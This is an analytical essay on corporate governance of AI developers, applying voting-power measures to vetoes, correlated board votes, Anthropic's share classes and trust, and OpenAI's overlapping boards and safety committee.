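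Tsebelis argues that whether stability is good depends on the circumstances. It is welcome when it protects something worth keeping, such as established civil rights. It is harmful when the status quo is bad, or when an outside shock upsets a process that used to work, as the oil shocks did to economic growth in the 1970s. Coleman found that the voting rules of the United Nations Security Council, where five countries have vetoes, nearly immobilised it from the start, and that enlarging it made it even less able to act.

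A veto preserves the status quo, which for an AI developer depends on the kind of decision. A veto over releasing a model favours caution, because the status quo is an unreleased model. But a veto over changes to the safety policy can block improvements as well as dilution. That could quickly become a serious problem, since a test that was demanding in January may be too easy by June. A developer could avoid much of this by requiring the veto holder's consent only for steps that add risk, and letting an ordinary majority adopt precautions. People would sometimes disagree about which steps add risk, but that seems better than letting a veto block precautions.

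The seven-member board shows the same effect when its members vote by coin toss instead of by preference. A release still needs four votes, and every veto holder must vote for it.

| Members with a veto | Proposals that pass | Chance that a given veto holder is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64/128 = 50% | no veto holders |
| 1 | 42/128 = 33% | 42/64 = 0.66 |
| 2 | 26/128 = 20% | 26/64 = 0.41 |
| 3 | 15/128 = 12% | 15/64 = 0.23 |
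| 7 | 1/128 = 0.8% | 1/64 = 0.02 |

### When several people block at once

In the last column of that table, a member of a board on which everyone has a veto is decisive in 1 of 64 votes, whereas a member with no veto under plain majority rule is decisive in 20 of 64. Giving everyone a veto therefore appears to remove nearly all of each member's power, even though any one of them can now stop any release.

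If two veto holders both vote against a release, neither is decisive, because the other's objection would have stopped it anyway. Each therefore scores zero on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for that vote, even though the release failed only because of their objections.

Abizadeh and Vetta (2022), in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, propose five postulates that formally test for this kind of oddity. The postulates are conditions that a reasonable measure ought to satisfy when some voters can block.

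Under the two subadditivity postulates, when people merge into a bloc that always votes together, the bloc's power score shouldn't exceed the sum of its members' separate scores. The weak version covers blocs made up entirely of veto holders, while the strong version covers any bloc with at least one veto holder.

Under the two minimum-power postulates, if a group of *k* people can pass a proposal by themselves, a veto holder in that group should have at least 1/*k* of a dictator's power. The weak version applies when everyone in the group has a veto, and the strong version applies even when some don't.

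Under the added-blocker postulate, if an outsider gains a veto and nothing else changes, the existing members' power to get proposals passed should keep the same proportions.

| Postulate | Penrose-Banzhaf | Shapley-Shubik | Recursive Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak subadditivity | fails | satisfies | satisfies |
| Strong subadditivity | fails | fails | satisfies |
| Weak minimum power | fails | satisfies | satisfies |
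| Strong minimum power | fails | satisfies | satisfies |
| Added blocker | satisfies | fails | satisfies |

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure's four failures amount to two problems, because any measure that fails the weak version of a requirement also fails the strong version. Both problems appear when decisions must be unanimous. With three voters, each scores 1/4, for a total of 3/4, but if they merge into one bloc, the bloc scores 1 because it decides everything. With seven voters, each scores 1/64, far below the required minimum of 1/7.

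A small committee shows where the Shapley-Shubik index fails. Suppose a release needs the approval of the chair and at least one of two colleagues. The chair's index is 2/3 and each colleague's is 1/6. If the chair and one colleague merge, they control every decision and their joint index is 1, which is more than the 5/6 they had separately. If instead an outside body gains a veto over the committee, the chair's index falls to 5/12 and each colleague's to 1/12. The ratio of the chair's index to a colleague's rises from 4 to 5, even though the outside body can block all three members equally.

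The measure that satisfies all five is Abizadeh and Vetta's own. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, give partial credit to people who helped to produce an outcome without being decisive. For each pattern of votes, a member's score works like this:

1. A decisive member scores 1.
2. A member on the losing side scores 0.
3. For any other member, switch one vote on the winning side at a time, keep the cases in which the outcome stays the same, and average the member's scores in those cases. If the member still isn't decisive in one of them, repeat the step there.

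Under majority rule, a 3–0 vote can become a 2–1 vote in three ways, depending on which member switches. Each member is decisive in two of these three cases, so each scores 2/3. The Recursive Measure is the average of such scores over all patterns of votes.

With three veto holders, a lone objector scores 1, two objectors score 1/2 each, and three score 1/3 each. If all three vote yes, each scores 1, since any of them could have stopped the release. Each veto holder's average score over the eight possible voting patterns is 5/12, compared with 1/4 on the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. With seven veto holders, these figures fall to 0.15 and 0.016, respectively.

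An assessor should probably still use Penrose-Banzhaf to judge whether a particular veto changes what a company does. On a board with seven vetoes, removing one would change the result in only one of 128 voting patterns, so the low score accurately reflects that each veto is nearly redundant given the other six. Some of the postulates also rest on comparing a group's power with the sum of its members' scores, and Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up scores as if power were money. The chances that different people are decisive overlap, so their sum has no clear meaning.

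Scores for individual vetoes can mislead about the effect of the whole set. Somebody could show that each of the seven vetoes makes almost no difference and wrongly conclude that the company can safely abolish all of them, which would raise the share of proposals that pass from 1 in 128 to 64 in 128. Where a developer has several overlapping safeguards, an assessor should work out what happens without each one and then without any of them. The Recursive Measure can help flag this overlap, because a veto holder who scores much higher on it than on Penrose-Banzhaf tends to object when others do. It is also the better guide to who deserves credit or blame for a joint decision.

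### Why anyone would assume coin tosses

Some voting power measures treat each vote as a coin toss, but directors do not decide on model releases at random. Tsebelis and Geoffrey Garrett criticised voting power measures as useless because they ignore what voters want and who sets the agenda. Felsenthal and Machover reply that the measures describe rules and are not forecasts of behaviour. They compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which gives people the same rights without promising them the same success. Coleman had made the same point in 1968, writing that an analysis of formal power gives no basis for predicting behaviour, though it is a useful input to such predictions.

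Petróczy and Csató calculate that only 13.2% of the possible combinations of countries are large enough to pass a proposal under the current voting rule of the Council of the European Union. We should expect the Council to pass a much larger share of the proposals it considers. Felsenthal and Machover quote an experienced practitioner who said of an earlier version of the rule that negotiators eventually find a consensus, or at least enough votes. They reply that those negotiations are a series of straw polls held with the formal vote in mind, so the rule still affects what negotiators accept.

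Felsenthal and Machover see these measures as mainly useful for designing rules, when the drafter has to set aside what current members want. A company choosing between two draft charters can learn that one of them halves the other directors' power, without predicting who those directors will be. Felsenthal and Machover also offer the measures as the best available long-run estimate of actual power when nobody knows what future members will want or what they will vote on. That argument is weaker for an AI developer, because outsiders often know who appoints the directors and what information the directors share, and directors with a common appointer or shared information tend to vote alike.

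The coin-toss figure is still useful as a benchmark. If V has a veto over a seven-member board but is decisive in only 1 vote in 100 instead of 42 in 64, the assessor should look for the cause in the people and in how decisions reach them, not in the wording of the rule.

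## Worked example: Anthropic's trust, founders and board

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. That day, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked who at the company can say no when commercial interests conflict with its mission. Trustees, founders, employees, public shareholders and directors all vote, but on different things. An assessor has to work out each group's power separately and then trace how one vote affects the next.

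### Five classes of share

Anthropic set out the rules in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of common stock, of which the public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
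|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
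| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' and the trust's powers together as if they were percentages of one vote. The founders' 50.1% decides general stockholder matters, including the election of any director the trust doesn't choose. The trust doesn't vote on those matters, but it elects most of the board.

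Five trustees cast the Class T vote as a unit. By Anthropic's account, they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four were in place in October 2026: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

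If the trust needs three votes to act, each member of a full trust is decisive with probability 0.375, as on any five-member committee that decides by majority. With one seat empty, that probability stays the same, but the share of motions that pass falls from 16/32 to 5/16 because it is harder to get three votes from four trustees than from five. A vacancy therefore makes the trust less likely to act without reducing any remaining trustee's power, as measured by the probability of being decisive.

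Anthropic added the founders' share during the filing process, after a first draft of the S-1 that didn't include it, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Any four of the seven founders control the share, and each founder's vote is decisive in 20 of the 64 ways the other six can vote, as on a seven-member board. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that the founders could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F vote.

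### When public shareholders have any power

On general matters, the founders' 50.1% of the vote normally makes Class A shareholders dummies, meaning voters who cannot change the outcome. Somebody who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the vote and still lose to the founders. Issuing more Class A shares wouldn't change this, because the founders' percentage is fixed. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Anthropic warned investors they generally could not affect an outcome "regardless of how they vote".

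The exception is a deadlock among the founders. If no majority of them agrees, the Class F share splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the side with a majority of Class A wins. With seven founders, a deadlock would require an abstention or a choice among more than two options, because if all seven vote yes or no, one side must have at least four votes.

If one founder leaves and nobody takes the seat, the remaining six can then split three to three, which happens in 20 of their 64 possible voting patterns. If they voted by coin toss, public shareholders would decide 31% of general matters. The real figure is surely far lower, because the seven founders left OpenAI together and have stayed together since. The founders would also have a say in any Class A vote that followed a tie. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million Class A shares for each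 of the seven, including options and similar awards, for a total of about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly a tenth of the company.

The Class F share lapses if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days. A founder can lose their place by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, although The Straits Times reports that successors count towards the minimum. If decisions still require a majority of the remaining members, two people could direct 50.1% of the vote when only three are left.

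After the founders' share lapses, Class A shareholders would decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust's share has no expiry date. The blogger Zvi predicts in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, but he expects the founders to keep control until well after AI has transformed the world. An assessor should therefore assume that the founders' share will still be in force for the decisions that matter most to safety.

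### Who chooses the seven directors

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common stockholders elected two directors before the flotation: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust chose the other four directors. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust's appointees had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan joined. That majority lasted about a month, because Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by early October.

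Reports differ on who would choose one of the seven directors after Anthropic's IPO. The Straits Times, reporting on a September draft of the filing, gave four seats to the trust and three to the Class F and Class A stockholders, who would elect the two Amodeis and a director Anthropic had yet to name. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* gives the trust and the stockholders three seats each. The trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

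These accounts are compatible if the trust formally has four seats and one of them carries a condition. Zvi's reading of the S-1 partly supports this, since he describes the trust's directors as a majority but calls one of their seats "trickier". The main source for the details of the condition is Head Topics, which used AI to help compile its story from a news report. These details are uncertain, so an assessor should calculate the trust's power with and without the condition.

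If the condition holds, the founders' share lets them elect three directors and makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Controlled companies can claim an exemption from the rule that only independent directors may sit on the nominating committee, and Financial Express reports that Anthropic expects to use the exemption. The founders' voting majority could therefore let them sit on the committee that must approve the seventh director.

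### Blocs of three, three and one

Suppose the trust's three directors always vote together, as people with the same appointer often do, and so do the founders' three. The board then has two blocs of three votes and a seventh director with one. A decision needs four votes, so any two of these three voters can pass it, but none can pass it alone. Each decides the outcome when the other two disagree, which happens half the time if they vote by coin toss. The seventh director therefore has as much voting power as either bloc.

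| How the directors vote | Trust's three | Founders' three | Seventh director |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven independently | 20/64 each | 20/64 each | 20/64 |
| Two blocs and an independent seventh | 1/2 as a bloc | 1/2 as a bloc | 1/2 |
| Founders' three as a bloc, the rest independently | 1/8 each | 7/8 as a bloc | 1/8 |
| Two blocs, seventh always with the founders' bloc | 0 | 1 | part of the founders' bloc |
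| Two blocs, seventh always with the trust's bloc | 1 | 0 | part of the trust's bloc |

The last row also describes a board on which the trust has four unconditional seats and its directors vote together. The trust's formal power can therefore range from none to complete control of the board, depending on who the seventh director is. If that director sided with the founders nine times out of ten, the trust's bloc would be decisive only one time in ten.

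A group's power also depends on whether its members vote together. If the founders' three directors vote as a bloc and the other four vote independently, the bloc decides the outcome unless those four are unanimous. That happens in only 2 of their 16 voting patterns, which gives the figure of 7/8. The minority would therefore usually determine the outcome, even though the trust would have chosen or nominated a majority of the board. A safety trust ought to appoint independent-minded directors, but they are weaker against a united bloc than directors who vote together.

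Leaving the seventh seat empty also affects the balance of power on the board. loops writes that, under the certificate of incorporation in force before the flotation, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. After Kreps left, the board had three directors from the trust and three from stockholders. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis and the trust's directors had voted together, Dario Amodei could have broken every tie between the two groups, leaving the trust's directors unable to pass or block anything on their own.

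If that tie-break survived the flotation, founders who dislike the trust's nominee could withhold consent, keep the seat empty and win every tied vote in the meantime. Without the tie-break, an evenly split board of six couldn't act. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't generally require the board to approve a release, so a deadlocked board couldn't stop one.

A simple change would remove this incentive. The trust could be allowed to fill the seat without the nominating committee's consent if the committee had not accepted any of the trust's nominees within, say, 60 days. The founders could still reject a poor candidate, but they would gain nothing by rejecting everyone.

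### From the trustees to a release

The trust has no direct veto over a model release. Popular AI reports that Anthropic's S-1 expressly denies trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors and advising its leaders.

Suppose the trustees want to stop a launch that the chief executive supports. They have to agree among themselves, then persuade their directors or replace them with people who share their concern. The directors then need four votes to overrule the chief executive. Under the 3-3-1 arrangement, the trustees can replace only three directors on their own authority, so even a unanimous trust can't guarantee a fourth vote. With four unconditional seats, the trust could guarantee that vote if it found like-minded directors in time.

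Suppose the trust's directors always voted as the trustees wanted. A trustee on a full trust is decisive within it with probability 0.375, and the trust's bloc is decisive on the board half the time, so the trustee's chance of settling a board vote is 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.19. The same calculation gives a founder 0.31 × 0.5, or about 0.16. The trustees' real figure should be lower, because directors aren't supposed to take orders from whoever elected them. The calculation also leaves out the power founders have from running the company.

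The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust the right to approve risk reports that rely on marginal risk, which comes close to a veto. The trust also approves the choice of outside reviewers, and *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) adds that the trust can request an external review. These rights are useful, but they cover only some decisions, and a change to the policy could remove them.

The company must also warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. As loops suggests, the purpose is presumably to let the trust respond through its directors. This duty may not apply to an ordinary launch, because transferring a model to another organisation differs from releasing it to customers.

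### Who can overrule the trust

The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The company hadn't published the trust's detailed terms, and stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust.

The concern had a solid basis. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, had explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" to protect stockholders from the trustees. The required supermajority would grow as the company learned from experience and its technology became more powerful.

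The risk to the trust depends on the voting threshold and who holds the votes. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated source check, puts the general threshold at 85% after November 2024, and lists another route with a separate 75% requirement for the founders' voting stock. At 85%, any group with more than 15% of the votes could save the trust by withholding them. This is strong protection against a few angry investors, but it fails if the founders and the large investors agree to end the trust.

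Investors' power to terminate the trust still troubled outsiders shortly before the flotation. Fortune (2026) called it a "kill switch". The magazine also described a Harvard paper in which Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though not because it had resolved the tension between profit and mission.

Since 2024, the trust's appointees have become a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic had promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would elect a majority within four years, and it took less than three. The company also made far more of the structure public in its S-1. But the founders' share now lets them outvote everyone else on general matters, and Zvi concludes that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees get their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

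If an override needs both groups, either group can veto it and the trust can't. Outside investors can no longer override the trust by themselves, which answers much of the 2024 criticism. But the trust is supposed to check the people who run the company, and those people now hold one of the two approvals needed to override it. Employees might refuse to help them, though OpenAI's staff revolted in support of their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's staff would also have votes.

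### The company's case for the design

When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Trustees hold no equity, so they lose no money if a launch is delayed. The founders' share is meant to protect the mission from investors who want faster returns, and Anthropic argues in its filing that the seven are "distinctly equipped" to look after it. According to The Straits Times, the company cites two examples of commercial restraint: it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and it chose not to build image and video generators. These examples are evidence of what the company's leaders have been willing to give up, but they don't show that the trust made them do it.

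The slow route from trustees to management is partly deliberate. According to TIME, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. They would have been much less willing to accept a trust that could halt a launch overnight. Morley and colleagues modestly described the trust they had built as an experiment in pursuing both profit and the public good.

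One commenter on the AI Lab Watch post suggested that the trust's purpose might be to free Anthropic's leaders from shareholders' claims instead of restraining them. A reply in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that public benefit corporation status already gives directors much of that freedom. That seems legally correct, but the trust also lets people outside the company remove directors, which public benefit corporation status does not.

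NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* argues that the founders will probably keep agreeing with Dario Amodei, and that stakes of about $20 billion each give them a large interest in the company's growth. If so, seven votes inside Founder LLC are little more of a check than one.

That makes the trustees' judgement more important, and Zvi thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. None of the four is an AI researcher by profession, but a trustee can be concerned about AI without being an expert in it. A business ethics professor who posts as spokeydoke noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. A trustee who takes that possibility seriously might choose directors willing to stop a launch, but those directors would still need the seventh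 director's vote to be sure of stopping it.

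## Correlated votes: when members tend to agree

If five directors voted by coin toss, they would on average split three to two in 20 votes out of 32 and agree unanimously in only 2. Few real boards split that often, because directors read the same briefing, often owe their seats to the same people, and usually see a proposal only after management has decided to back it. Most of their votes are therefore lopsided, so an ordinary member's vote usually doesn't change the outcome.

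The coin-toss model does not account for directors who lean heavily towards approval, or for correlated votes, where one director's yes makes another's more likely. Either feature would make the model's forecasts poor, and most boards probably have both.

### Calculating the chance of being decisive

The economists Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano set out a general method for calculating a member's chance of being decisive in *Assessing Success and Decisiveness in Voting Situations* (2005). It needs the voting rule and a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every possible pattern of votes. The member's chance is the total probability of the patterns in which switching their vote would change the outcome. The standard indices make different assumptions about those probabilities, as *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) points out.

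On a five-member committee that decides by majority, a member is decisive when the other four split two to two. If those four vote independently with even odds, the probability of this is 0.375.

Not knowing how the directors lean doesn't by itself change this figure. Petróczy and Csató describe a model of Straffin's in which each member has their own probability of voting yes, which could be anything from 0 to 1 and is independent of everyone else's. The figure in that model is still 0.375.

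A member's chance of being decisive falls to 0.2 if all the members share one such probability, which is the assumption behind the Shapley-Shubik index. Every number of yes votes among the other four, from zero to four, is then equally likely, so they split evenly one time in five.

Now suppose the members again vote independently, but each approves 90% of releases. The other four split evenly with probability 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.05.

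| How the five members vote | Chance that a member is decisive | Chance that a member succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with even odds | 0.375 | 0.69 |
| Even odds, but each pair agrees 60% of the time | 0.225 | 0.76 |
| All share one unknown leaning | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| Independently, each approving 90% | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Always together | 0 | 1 |

When members tend to agree, their success (how often they get their way) rises, while their decisiveness (how often their vote changes the outcome) falls. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, shows how far the two can diverge. If the members of a very large body share one unknown leaning, each gets their way about three quarters of the time, although hardly anyone's vote ever changes the outcome. If members instead vote independently, as if by coin toss, success falls to a half, the same rate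 as for someone with no power at all.

The second row of the table comes from a result in Serguei Kaniovski's *The Exact Bias of the Banzhaf Measure of Power* (2008). Kaniovski worked out the size of the error when votes depart from fair, independent coin tosses. Under simple majority rule with even odds, the error grows in a straight line with the correlation between members' votes. For a committee of five, the chance of being decisive is

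0.375 × (1 − 2*c*)

where *c* is the correlation between any two members' votes, and their votes have no further connection beyond these pairs. Two members who agree 60% of the time, instead of the 50% that coin tosses would give, have a correlation of 0.2. That modest amount of agreement removes 40% of each member's chance of being decisive.

A mild leaning toward approval reduces a member's chance of being decisive much less than correlation does. If members vote independently and each approves 60% of releases, that chance is still 0.35. It falls to 0.15 at 80% approval and 0.05 at 90%. An assessor can therefore ignore a slight tendency to approve, but should account for a slight tendency to vote with the other members.

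An assessor can't work out a director's decisiveness just from how often pairs of directors agree. When everyone shares one unknown leaning, each pair agrees two thirds of the time. Kaniovski's formula would convert that rate into a decisiveness of 0.125, but the true figure is 0.2, because the shared leaning also connects the other four members' votes as a group of four, beyond the connections between pairs.

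### Tests on real votes

Boards rarely publish their votes, but elections provide plenty of data. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tests the coin-toss model against American and European elections in jurisdictions of different sizes. Under the model, larger electorates should tend to have vote shares closer to 50%, because chance variations largely cancel out. A voter's chance of being decisive should then shrink only with the square root of the number of voters.

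The chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters, instead of the predicted 1/√*n*. Large jurisdictions had far fewer close elections than the model implied.

In a large electorate, correlation can greatly reduce each voter's chance of being decisive. If a million voters each tossed a coin, nearly every election would finish between 49.9% and 50.1%, and each voter would have about one chance in 1,250 of being decisive. If a shared swing also moved the result, typically by five percentage points either way, that chance would fall to about one in 125,000.

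The 1/*n* pattern describes electorates, so it isn't a forecast for a committee of five. But the failure arose because people respond to the same events, and committee members do too. Gelman and colleagues recommend estimating voting power from observed votes wherever they exist. They usually don't exist for an AI developer's board, so an honest estimate is a range calculated under several assumptions.

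*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 499,009 individual votes on 6,517 proposals from the online voting platform of Germany's Pirate Party. The average voter approved about 71% of proposals, partly because a proposal needed a minimum number of supporters before anyone could vote on it, which filtered out weak ones. A chief executive who drops bad launches before the board sees them has the same effect.

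Party members could also delegate their votes, and a few people collected more than a hundred. These people had a great deal of power according to the standard indices, but in practice they often voted with the majority and used less of that power than they could have. Indices that accounted for the tendency towards approval predicted results significantly better.

### High thresholds become easier to reach

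Correlation also affects how often a committee reaches its voting threshold. A committee that needs four votes out of five will rarely get them if each member votes by tossing a coin, but it will get them more often if its members tend to agree.

| Four votes out of five needed to act | Coin tosses | One shared, unknown leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that go ahead under an approval rule | 19% | 33% |
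| Releases that go ahead under a halt rule | 81% | 67% |

If each member's vote is a coin toss, the choice between the two rules changes the outcome of 62% of proposals. If members share a leaning, it changes 33%, and if they always agree, it changes none. OpenAI has not said which rule its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) follows. That omission matters most when members are divided, which is when outsiders would most like to know what happened, and less the more alike they think.

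### A sole veto holder

A person who can block a release alone can change the outcome even when the others aren't evenly divided. On the seven-member board, one member, V, has a veto, and a release needs four votes including V's. If each of the other six independently approves 90% of releases, at least three of them vote yes 99.9% of the time, and V can then change the outcome. Without the veto, V could change it only when the six split three to three, which happens 1.5% of the time.

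So agreement among the others greatly reduces an ordinary member's power but leaves a veto holder's almost intact. V will use that power less often, though, if V tends to follow the others. If V judges each release independently and objects to 10% of them, V changes about 10% of outcomes. If V instead follows the majority of the other six nine times in ten and judges independently otherwise, V changes only about 1% of outcomes, because the majority nearly always approves.

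| How V votes | Releases V could stop or allow | Outcomes V changes |
|---|---|---|
| Judges every release independently | 99.9% | 10% |
| Follows the majority nine times in ten | 99.9% | 1% |

The holder could change the outcome in both versions of V, but the holder's judgement actually changes it ten times as often in one version as in the other. Redrafting the rule would not close that gap, because the rule is the same in both rows.

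A developer needs a veto holder who makes different mistakes from the people proposing the release. Frequent objections aren't enough, because a veto holder who objected to one release in ten at random would change as many outcomes as a careful one who objected equally often, and most of the changes would be pointless. Suppose the chief executive fails to recognise 20 of every 100 dangerous models, and the veto holder has the same failure rate. If their failures are independent, the veto holder catches 16 of the 20 that the chief executive misses. If both miss the same models because they rely on one faulty briefing, the veto holder catches none, despite being just as good a judge in general.

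Agreement can also be a sign that the process works. If test results are plainly alarming, every competent director should vote to hold the release. Correlation is dangerous when directors make the same errors, and a tally of votes doesn't show whether directors who agree are right.

### How often directors dissent

*What Do Boards Really Do?* (Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, 2013) draws on detailed minutes of board and committee meetings, which outsiders almost never get, from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. Boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time. On 99% of the issues they discussed, they received only one option.

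At that rate, a safety committee that considered twenty releases a year would disagree with management about once every two years. The comparison is loose, because these were ordinary businesses making mostly routine decisions, and a frontier model launch should cause more disagreement than those did. But the rate is still a better starting estimate than a 50% chance of disagreement.

In the same minutes, boards that look passive on individual votes can look fairly active over a whole meeting. Directors asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues, and took an initiative of their own on about as many. In 63% of meetings, the board did at least one of these things or declined to vote with the chief executive.

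Companies listed in China disclose when an independent director dissents, which makes it possible to study individual directors. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, examined votes from 2004 to 2012. Directors with more reason to care about their future careers, judged by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Companies eventually rewarded those who dissented with more outside positions.

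Ma and Khanna (2016) found in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* that Chinese directors tended to dissent when their ties with the board's chair had broken down, often within 60 days of the director or the chair leaving. Some of those directors presumably had doubts earlier but kept quiet while the relationship lasted. If so, a unanimous vote can hide disagreement.

A unanimous vote can also follow disagreement that members settled beforehand. A manager who expects trouble often calls the directors before the meeting, learns that two of them want another month of testing, and puts the later date in the proposal. The minutes then record a unanimous vote for a plan that the two directors changed. Someone who sees only the tally can't distinguish this committee from one that approved the first draft without reading it.

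An assessor who can see the company's papers should compare the first version of each proposal with the version that passed, and check which changes came from the committee. If only the votes are available, the assessor should treat the dissent rate as a minimum estimate of how much the members disagreed. Neither method shows whether one strong personality persuaded the rest through informal influence.

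### OpenAI's overlapping boards

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, seven of its nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the board of the company that the nonprofit is supposed to control. The only exception was Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to let the mission and commercial success advance together.

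Having the same people on both the nonprofit's board and the company's board is reasonable for most business decisions. Two boards with different members could issue contradictory instructions, and directors who know the company well are harder to fool. But it is an odd arrangement for a check, because when the nonprofit reviews a company decision, the directors are mostly reviewing themselves.

In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, to its board. They also joined the board of the OpenAI company, so nine of the nonprofit's ten directors then sat on both boards. Not For Private Gain noted that Nubank and BNY are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

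Being a customer could push a director either way. A bank wants better models soon, and its chief executive may not want to annoy a supplier, but the bank would also suffer badly from an AI-assisted attack on the financial system. The safest conclusion is that two new directors with similar jobs and similar ties to OpenAI are more likely to agree than two strangers.

Other directors have more direct financial ties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman show that Altman and Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, is also chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner. D'Angelo's stake is especially relevant because he was on the SSC when it gained its power to delay launches, and he may still be.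 These ties give several directors a similar reason to welcome OpenAI's growth, though they don't prove that anyone has cast a bad vote.

The state agreements include measures to address divided loyalties. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission. The memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, provided by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training might help a director notice a conflict, but it's unlikely to make two directors who share an interest vote differently.

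The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be "independent" in the legal sense, which means they aren't employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides who qualifies. Votes are statistically independent only if knowing one doesn't help predict another, so the directors on a board could all be legally independent and still always vote the same way.

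### Paul Christiano's appointment and the October deadline

Both states required OpenAI to add, within a year of the restructuring, a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still complaining that OpenAI hadn't named one. The OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. Like Kolter, Christiano is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

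Whether that met the deadline depends slightly on the agreement. The Delaware Department of Justice announced a commitment to at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who would not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano satisfy that. California's wording is "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director (in addition to the SSC Chair)". If "current" means already a director in October 2025, a newcomer doesn't count, and one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to the nonprofit's board alone, which fits that reading.

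*OpenAI Report Card*, though critical of the company, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. That seems the fairer conclusion, since the evident purpose was to get a second director without a company seat. But under the other reading, moving an existing director would have reduced the number who serve on both boards from nine to eight. Adding Christiano left it at nine, now out of eleven.

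The campaigners also suggest that the appointment looks like public relations because it came soon after the Hugging Face attack. It may have been partly that, but a company's motive for appointing a director has little bearing on how that director later votes. Christiano's views also differ from what one would expect of a cosmetic choice. On the day of the appointment, Christiano wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

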